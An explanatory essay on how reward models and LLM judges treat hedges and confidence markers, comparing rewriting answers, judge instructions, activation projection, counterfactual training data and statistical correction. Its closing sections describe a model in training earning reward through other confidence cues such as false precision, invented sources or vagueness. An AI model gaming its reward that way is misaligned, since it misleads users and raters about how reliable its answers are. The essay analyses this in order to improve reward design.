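OpenAI's HealthBench gives points for appropriate hedging. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as 5,000 health conversations across seven themes, one of which is "Responding under uncertainty". Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader adds up the points for the criteria the reply meets, then divides the total by the sum of the positive points available. The result can't go below 0 or above 1.

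In one HealthBench example, a user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and refuses to give any more information. One criterion gives five points for appropriate hedging, and another gives five for answering the query and recommending professional advice. A reply that met both would score 1.0, while one that named a cause without hedging could score at most 0.5. HealthBench also counts appropriate signs of uncertainty toward accuracy, so its accuracy score depends partly on hedges.

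*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains models on scores of this kind, includes a question from a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply loses 10 points if it claims that the tea works as well as antidepressants, and gains 7 if it discusses the trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effects. The untrained model made the false claim, while the trained model rejected the demand for a definitive answer and separated the limited evidence from advice about treatment. The researchers picked this single case to illustrate their method, but it shows how a reward can teach a model to hedge when the rater sees the hedges.

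A careful neutralizer would leave many of these hedges alone. The rules for neutralizing keep both "I cannot provide a diagnosis based on the limited information", which states that the answer is unknown, and "may support mood", which reflects the strength of the evidence. A program that deleted every match on a word list would remove the second hedge, and the model would lose points it had earned.

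Criteria can also reward useful hedges without rewarding boilerplate. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores expressed uncertainty from 1 to 5, separately from other qualities. A generic "please consult a doctor" earns 2. A reply that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, earns 3. To earn 5, a reply has to separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, explain the important sources of doubt, and suggest a next step when that would help.

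Physicians seem able to apply hedging criteria about as consistently as other criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments and found that graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate for hedging was 19.2%, the lowest of the seven themes, compared with 30.0% for asking the user for missing information. These rates make the graders look somewhat more consistent than they were, because they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two graders judging at random at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time.

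The same study found that missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians can apparently agree on how a reply should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled. A developer who wants consistent ratings of hedging should therefore make sure the question is complete, unless the aim is to test whether the model asks for more information.

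OpenAI's newer *HealthBench Professional* covers care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. None of these categories is specifically about uncertainty, but three or more physicians write and review the criteria for each example, so the criteria can still reward a hedge where one is needed.

Short-answer tests usually measure only whether the answer is right. In the version of SimpleQA that OpenAI released in 2024, a judge model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I think it was 1932" and "It was 1932" both count as correct if 1932 is the right year and incorrect if it isn't. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Apart from refusals, SimpleQA's rules already ignore the differences that neutralizing removes. Neutralizing the replies first would suit this test well, because it would stop a judge model from rejecting correct answers that contain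 a hedge.

### Rating correctness first and confidence afterwards

A developer can keep the benefits of neutral text and still show raters the hedges by splitting the rating into two stages. The rater first marks each claim in the neutral version as right or wrong, so the model's tone can't influence those marks. The system then locks the marks and shows the original answer, hedges included, and the rater judges whether a user could safely act on it.

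*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on faulty AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. Those experiments concerned advice, not hedges, but the reasoning is similar. A confident tone can't lead a rater to skip checking "10 tonnes" if they have already marked it as wrong.

No person has to judge whether the model's confidence was justified, because a program can calculate this from the marks and the detector's list of hedges. Let y be 1 for a claim that the rater marked right and 0 for one marked wrong, and let p be 0.9 for a plain claim and 0.3 for a hedged one. A simple score is

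s = y − (p − y)²

which takes the correctness mark and subtracts the Brier penalty. It gives these values:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.99 |
| Correct and hedged | 0.51 |
| Incorrect and hedged | −0.09 |
| Incorrect and plain | −0.81 |

This is the ranking Fein and colleagues want, without ties. The developer can change how much confidence matters by multiplying the penalty, but a multiplier above 2.5 would rank a hedged wrong claim above a hedged right one.

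The score also rewards a model for hedging at the right time. If "I don't know" scores 0, a model scores highest on average by answering plainly when its chance of being right is above 60%, hedging when it is between 15% and 60%, and saying "I don't know" when it is below 15%. This requires only two levels of confidence, which helps because Liu and Cohan found that models barely distinguish one hedge from another.

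The method requires raters to mark every claim separately, which takes much longer than choosing the better of two answers. It also relies on their marks being right, because if a rater without an answer key misses an error, the score rewards the model for stating that error plainly. The program also needs an accurate detector, because a missed hedge on a wrong claim changes the claim's score from −0.09 to −0.81.

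### Showing a separate confidence label

Putting a confidence label such as "low" or "high" next to the neutral text takes the rater less effort, because it requires only one pass. But raters can penalize a "low" label just as they penalize a hedge.

Labels may also affect how carefully people check. Jain and colleagues asked paid raters to judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, showing its search results and selected evidence raised the raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing its verdict with a confidence score did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and score did worse than raters with no help.

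After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were on their own. The confidence score described how sure the fact-checker was of its verdict, whereas a neutralizer's label would describe how sure the original answer sounded. Raters might be more suspicious of that kind of label, but hiding it until they have marked the claims is still safer.

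### Exempting some kinds of question

A developer can also leave the hedges in where they are likely to matter, such as in medical, legal and forecasting answers. They matter most clearly in forecasts, because the degree of confidence is much of what the user asked for. "I think the bill will pass" and "The bill will certainly pass" are different forecasts, but a rewriter that deletes shields and boosters would make them identical. Legal answers often contain forecasts too, because whether a contract clause is enforceable may depend on what a court decides later.

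A judge model that marks down hedges will still do so in answers exempted from neutralization, so the penalty would fall only on the subjects where a developer most wants models to admit doubt. Exempted answers therefore need criteria like HealthBench's, which give points for a justified hedge and deduct them for an overclaim. The developer should also avoid comparing an exempted answer with a neutralized one.

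Choosing which answers to exempt from hedge removal by subject will miss some dangerous ones. A question about a bridge's weight limit falls outside medicine, law and forecasting, but a wrong answer could kill a driver who acts on it. It would be better to consider what a user is likely to do with the answer, and to keep the hedges whenever a mistake would do serious harm and the user could still check before acting.

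## How does rewriting compare with correcting the rater?

Instead of rewriting answers, a developer can correct the rater by instructing it to ignore tone, removing the penalty on hedges from inside a reward model, retraining the reward model, or adjusting the ratings statistically afterwards. These methods can't accidentally change a claim in an answer, as rewriting can. But some require access to the reward model's weights, and instructions, which are the easiest to try, have had mixed results.

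### Telling the judge to ignore tone

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tried two extra prompts on one of its five judges, Llama-3-70B. One added the sentence "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The other had the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judge lost when the correct answer contained a hedge.

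| Prompt | Judging one correct answer with an answer key | Choosing between a correct answer and a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With the warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The paper's conclusion that both prompts made the judge more robust holds for comparisons, but both prompts increased the penalty for hedges when the judge saw one correct answer at a time. With reasoning, the judge accepted 93.6% of correct answers in plain wording and only 80.0% of those with hedges.

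Some of the improvement in comparisons probably has little to do with hedges. Reasoning also raised the judge's accuracy from 88.5% to 94.8% when both answers were plain, and a judge that can tell which answer is right has less reason to rely on tone.

The warning's wording may explain why it had so little effect. It describes the markers as deceptive but gives no instruction for handling them, which could lead a judge to distrust hedged answers. A judge that reasons at length may also be more likely to treat some hedges as refusals. A more specific instruction, such as to treat "I think it was 1932" the same as "It was 1932", might work better, especially with newer judges, but the paper did not test one.

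Reasoning also only partly reduces other style biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

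A judge can improve overall without becoming less biased. When Soumik combined reasoning with a scoring rubric and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge each pair in both orders, its agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its formatting bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who adds an instruction about hedges should therefore test whether the judge still penalizes hedging, using pairs that differ only in their hedges, rather than rely on overall agreement.

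People can receive the same instruction, but it may change little if they still have no time to check facts.

### Removing an "uncertainty" direction from a reward model

A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a small final layer turns that list into a score. If hedges shift the activation in a consistent direction, a developer can find that direction and remove it before the final layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues found this direction in three steps.

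1. They wrote each answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. They ran both versions through the reward model and recorded the activation at the last word fragment of each.
3. They subtracted the average activation of the plain versions from that of the hedged versions and scaled the result to length 1.

If the result is p, the corrected activation for any new answer with activation h is

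h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activation extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

In a toy example, a reward model's activations contain only two numbers, and its score is the first number minus half the second. A plain answer has the activation (2, 1) and scores 1.5, while its hedged version has (2, 3) and scores 0.5. The direction from plain to hedged is (0, 1), so the correction sets the second number to 0 for both versions, and both then score 2. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and hedging doesn't shift every answer in exactly the same direction, so the corrected scores match less closely.

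Before the correction, hedging the correct answer lowered the accuracy of the five reward models by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). After the correction, the effect of hedging ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On school maths questions, the model that had led a public ranking rated a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one 26.5% of the time before the correction and 68.1% after.

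The correction helped less with wrong answers. The corrected models preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one in 44% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Indifference to hedging would give about 50%, so in many cases the correction removed the old preference without establishing the correct one, for the hedged answer.

Still, corrected scores can differ between the plain and hedged versions of an answer, a difference that neutralizing removes before rating. When a reward model could pick out the correct answer in plain wording, it tended to give the plain version of that answer a higher corrected score than the hedged one. When it could not, the hedged version tended to score higher. Training on these scores could therefore reward hedging on hard questions. But these would be questions that are hard for the reward model, so a stronger model in training might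 learn to hedge on questions it can answer.

Removing the direction left the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1%. The correction also worked on answers unlike those used to find the direction. Where the original and corrected models disagreed about a RewardBench 2 answer, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choice as expressing more uncertainty.

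Removing too much of a confidence direction from a reward model can destroy useful information. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and whether it got the question right. They then found directions for the three labels and removed them at different strengths, denoted α. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 before removal to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 0.35 before removal, about the same at α = 0.5, and 0.13 at α = 1. A developer therefore has to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

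The method requires being able to read and change a reward model's activations, so it can't be used on human raters or on judge models that a developer can reach only through another company's interface.

### Training data that separates tone from preference

Adding training examples in which hedged answers win can weaken a reward model's penalty on hedges.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* did this in 2024 with numerical confidence scores. Its researchers took pairs of answers in which raters had preferred one, and added a random high or low score out of ten to each answer. They then trained an existing reward model further by minimizing

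−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. Nobody has to label answers as right or wrong, but the method depends on the raters' choices. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident, the reward model learns to prefer high confidence on that answer.

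The same paper's other method leaves the reward model alone and comes close to neutralizing. A program removes the confidence score from the answer, and the reward model scores what remains. A formula then brings the confidence back in:

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the stated confidence, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model said it was 90% sure and 1.2 if it said 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that the reward model scores above average and lowers it for those below. This is similar to the two-stage rating described earlier, but it uses the reward model's score instead of a check of the facts.

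Both methods brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. With Llama-3-8B on a set of common-sense questions, ordinary reinforcement learning left an average gap of 0.173 between stated confidence and accuracy. The retrained reward model reduced the gap to 0.121 and the formula reduced it to 0.046, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. But the confidence scores became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, they got 0.58 after ordinary training, 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the formula. The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence overall, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

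*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied a similar idea to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. It took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer, and trained reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to this new version. On average, the reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon.

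Hedges were not among the five features, and applying the same method to them would backfire, because adding hedges only to rejected answers would further train the reward model to score hedged answers lower. A developer who wants hedges not to affect the score should add them equally often to chosen and rejected answers. A developer who wants to reward justified doubt should pair hedged and plain versions of the same answer, and label the hedged version as better only when the answer is wrong.

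### Adjusting the ratings afterwards

Public leaderboards often rank models by fitting a strength to each from thousands of pairwise votes. The formula is the one used for reward models, and a developer can add a term for style:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ(m_a − m_b))

Here q_A and q_B are the strengths of the two models, m_a and m_b are the numbers of hedges in their answers, and γ is the effect of one extra hedge. The fit estimates the strengths and γ together, and the leaderboard shows only the strengths.

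Suppose γ is −0.2 and model A uses three more hedges per answer than model B. If each wins half the votes, the extra hedges lower A's score by 0.6 points, so its strength must be 0.6 points higher than B's. With equal hedging, A would win about 65% of the time.

Leaderboards already correct for other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* cites a 2024 post by Chatbot Arena's developers about separating style from substance in the site's rankings, which are based on visitors' votes on pairs of answers. Soumik mentions a related correction that estimates how often a model would win if answer lengths were equal.

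Statistical control works with human votes and leaves the text unchanged. It can use a fairly crude detector, because errors in individual answers average out over many votes. But if the detector misses more of one model's hedges than another's, the ranking will still be wrong.

The main weakness of correcting the rater is that γ describes a correlation. When hedged answers lose votes for being wrong, the fit may attribute those losses to the hedges, and the correction then raises a hedging model's score too much. Comparing two versions of the same answer avoids this problem because the content stays the same.

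Training compares answers to the same question, and a correction fitted to a whole dataset may also be wrong for those answers. Fein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt and tried two corrections for length. Removing a length direction from the activations worked better than a correction based on the overall relationship between length and score.

### How much a common style can fix

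Rewriting answers in a common style helps when the judge is reacting to style, as it did with self-preference in *Beyond the Surface*. Soumik recommends normalizing formatting before judging for a similar reason. Two people preferred markdown in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97%. None of the strategies in that study normalizes the text, so Soumik infers the recommendation from the size of the bias.

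Rewriting an answer's style does little when the judge misunderstands its content. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models use a reference solution and a marking scheme to grade 224 exam solutions by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of them. In a sample of 50, two human graders never differed by that much.

The researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the students' logic. The judge was still at least two points out on 88.9% of them and matched the expert's mark exactly on only 2.8%. Even this small improvement may be partly luck, because grading the worst cases a second time will usually bring a few closer to the right mark. Better prompts did not help either. Adding a verification step raised the share of large errors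 from 28.7% to 34.8%.

Untidy working is different from hedging, so the 88.9% figure doesn't show how many hedge-related errors a neutralizer would fix. But it is a reason not to expect neutral wording to repair a judge's mistakes in general. Mao and colleagues found that the judge often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooked gaps in an argument. A judge that does this with a student's proof will probably do it with a chatbot's answer too, with or without hedges.

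### The methods compared

The table compares the five approaches for a developer who wants to stop hedges and boosters from affecting ratings.

| Method | Access needed | Works with human raters | Risk to meaning | Cost per answer | Can it reward calibrated hedging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The answer's text | Yes | High without checks | At least one model call, plus checks | Only with a second rating that uses the original |
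| Instruction | The judge's prompt | Possibly | None | A few words, or more if the judge reasons | Yes, if it asks for this instead of telling the judge to ignore tone |
| Activation projection | The reward model's activations | No | None to the text, but it can remove useful information from the score | Almost nothing | Partly |
| New training data | The reward model's weights | No | None to the answer being rated | Nothing extra after training | Yes, if the examples favour doubt on wrong answers |
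| Statistical control | Many ratings and a count of markers | Yes | None | Almost nothing | No, because it applies the same correction to right and wrong answers |

Rewriting is rarely too expensive to use. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, one short rewrite costs about 0.1 cents. Soumik estimates that judging one pair in both orders costs about 0.1 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. Having people check samples of the rewrites costs more than the rewriting itself.

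Rewriting has its clearest advantage with human raters, because editing activations works only on models and statistical control is too coarse to correct a single rating. For a reward model that the developer owns, projection and new training data avoid the risk that rewriting will change an output's meaning, and they can still let the model reward some hedging. A developer who rents a judge model can only change the prompt, rewrite the text or adjust the results.

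### Where the training pressure goes

Even if "definitely" stops raising the reward, a model in training can still earn a higher reward through other cues that make an answer sound reliable, and a detector of hedges and boosters will miss most of them.

A neutralizer leaves false precision in place. "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932" sounds as if the writer looked it up, even if the model guessed the day. The neutralizer also keeps phrases like "According to the city archive", even if the model invented the source. Unlike the word "definitely", an invented date or source is something the rater can check and mark wrong, but this helps only if the rater does check.

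A model could instead become vague. "The bridge opened between the wars" is hard to fault and contains no hedge that the rules would delete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness and chose the vague version far more often than people did. Formatting is another possible cue, since most of the judges in Soumik's study strongly favoured markdown.

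Neutralizing doesn't necessarily push the model toward these other cues. If each cue adds a fixed amount to the rating, an exact date raises the rating as much after neutralizing as before. The pressure to use the other cues increases if the rater treats one sign of confidence as a substitute for another, or if training can change the model only by a limited amount and none of that change goes toward boosters anymore. Either way, the remaining bias is in cues the developer isn't checking.

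Correcting the rater can also move the problem. Fein and colleagues suggest that when a bias is hard to separate from real quality and from other biases, removing one direction may redirect the bias. They could not make a reward model agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making it agree less with correct ones or causing other problems.

Corrections can also overshoot. Reward models used to favour long answers, and developers of newer ones chose training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school maths problems, using correct solutions of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older reward model chose the correct solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was short and 83.7% when it was padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct solution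 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was padded.

Training on the counterfactual examples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also overcorrected. The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker. Further training against both features raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. A correction for hedges could fail in the same way, producing a reward model that scores plainly right answers higher when they begin with "I'm not sure". A developer should therefore measure the penalty for hedges before correcting it, and again afterwards, separately for right and wrong answers.

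No published experiment appears to have used a rewriter to remove hedges and boosters from answers and then trained a language model on ratings of the rewritten answers. The closest is the 2024 method from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that removes the stated confidence before scoring. That confidence was a number in a fixed format, so removing it took no judgment about meaning, and at most a quarter of the training prompts asked for it. Fein and colleagues tested how corrected reward models choose between finished answers, but they did not train a model on the corrected scores.

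The missing experiment would train three copies of one model from the same starting point, one on ordinary ratings, one on ratings of neutralized answers, and one on scores from a corrected reward model. The researchers would then compare the copies' accuracy and check whether each copy's hedges fall on its wrong answers. They would also need to track the number of exact figures, named sources, headings and words per answer during training. If those counts rise in the copy trained on ratings of neutralized answers while its accuracy stays the same, that copy has learned another way to sound sure.
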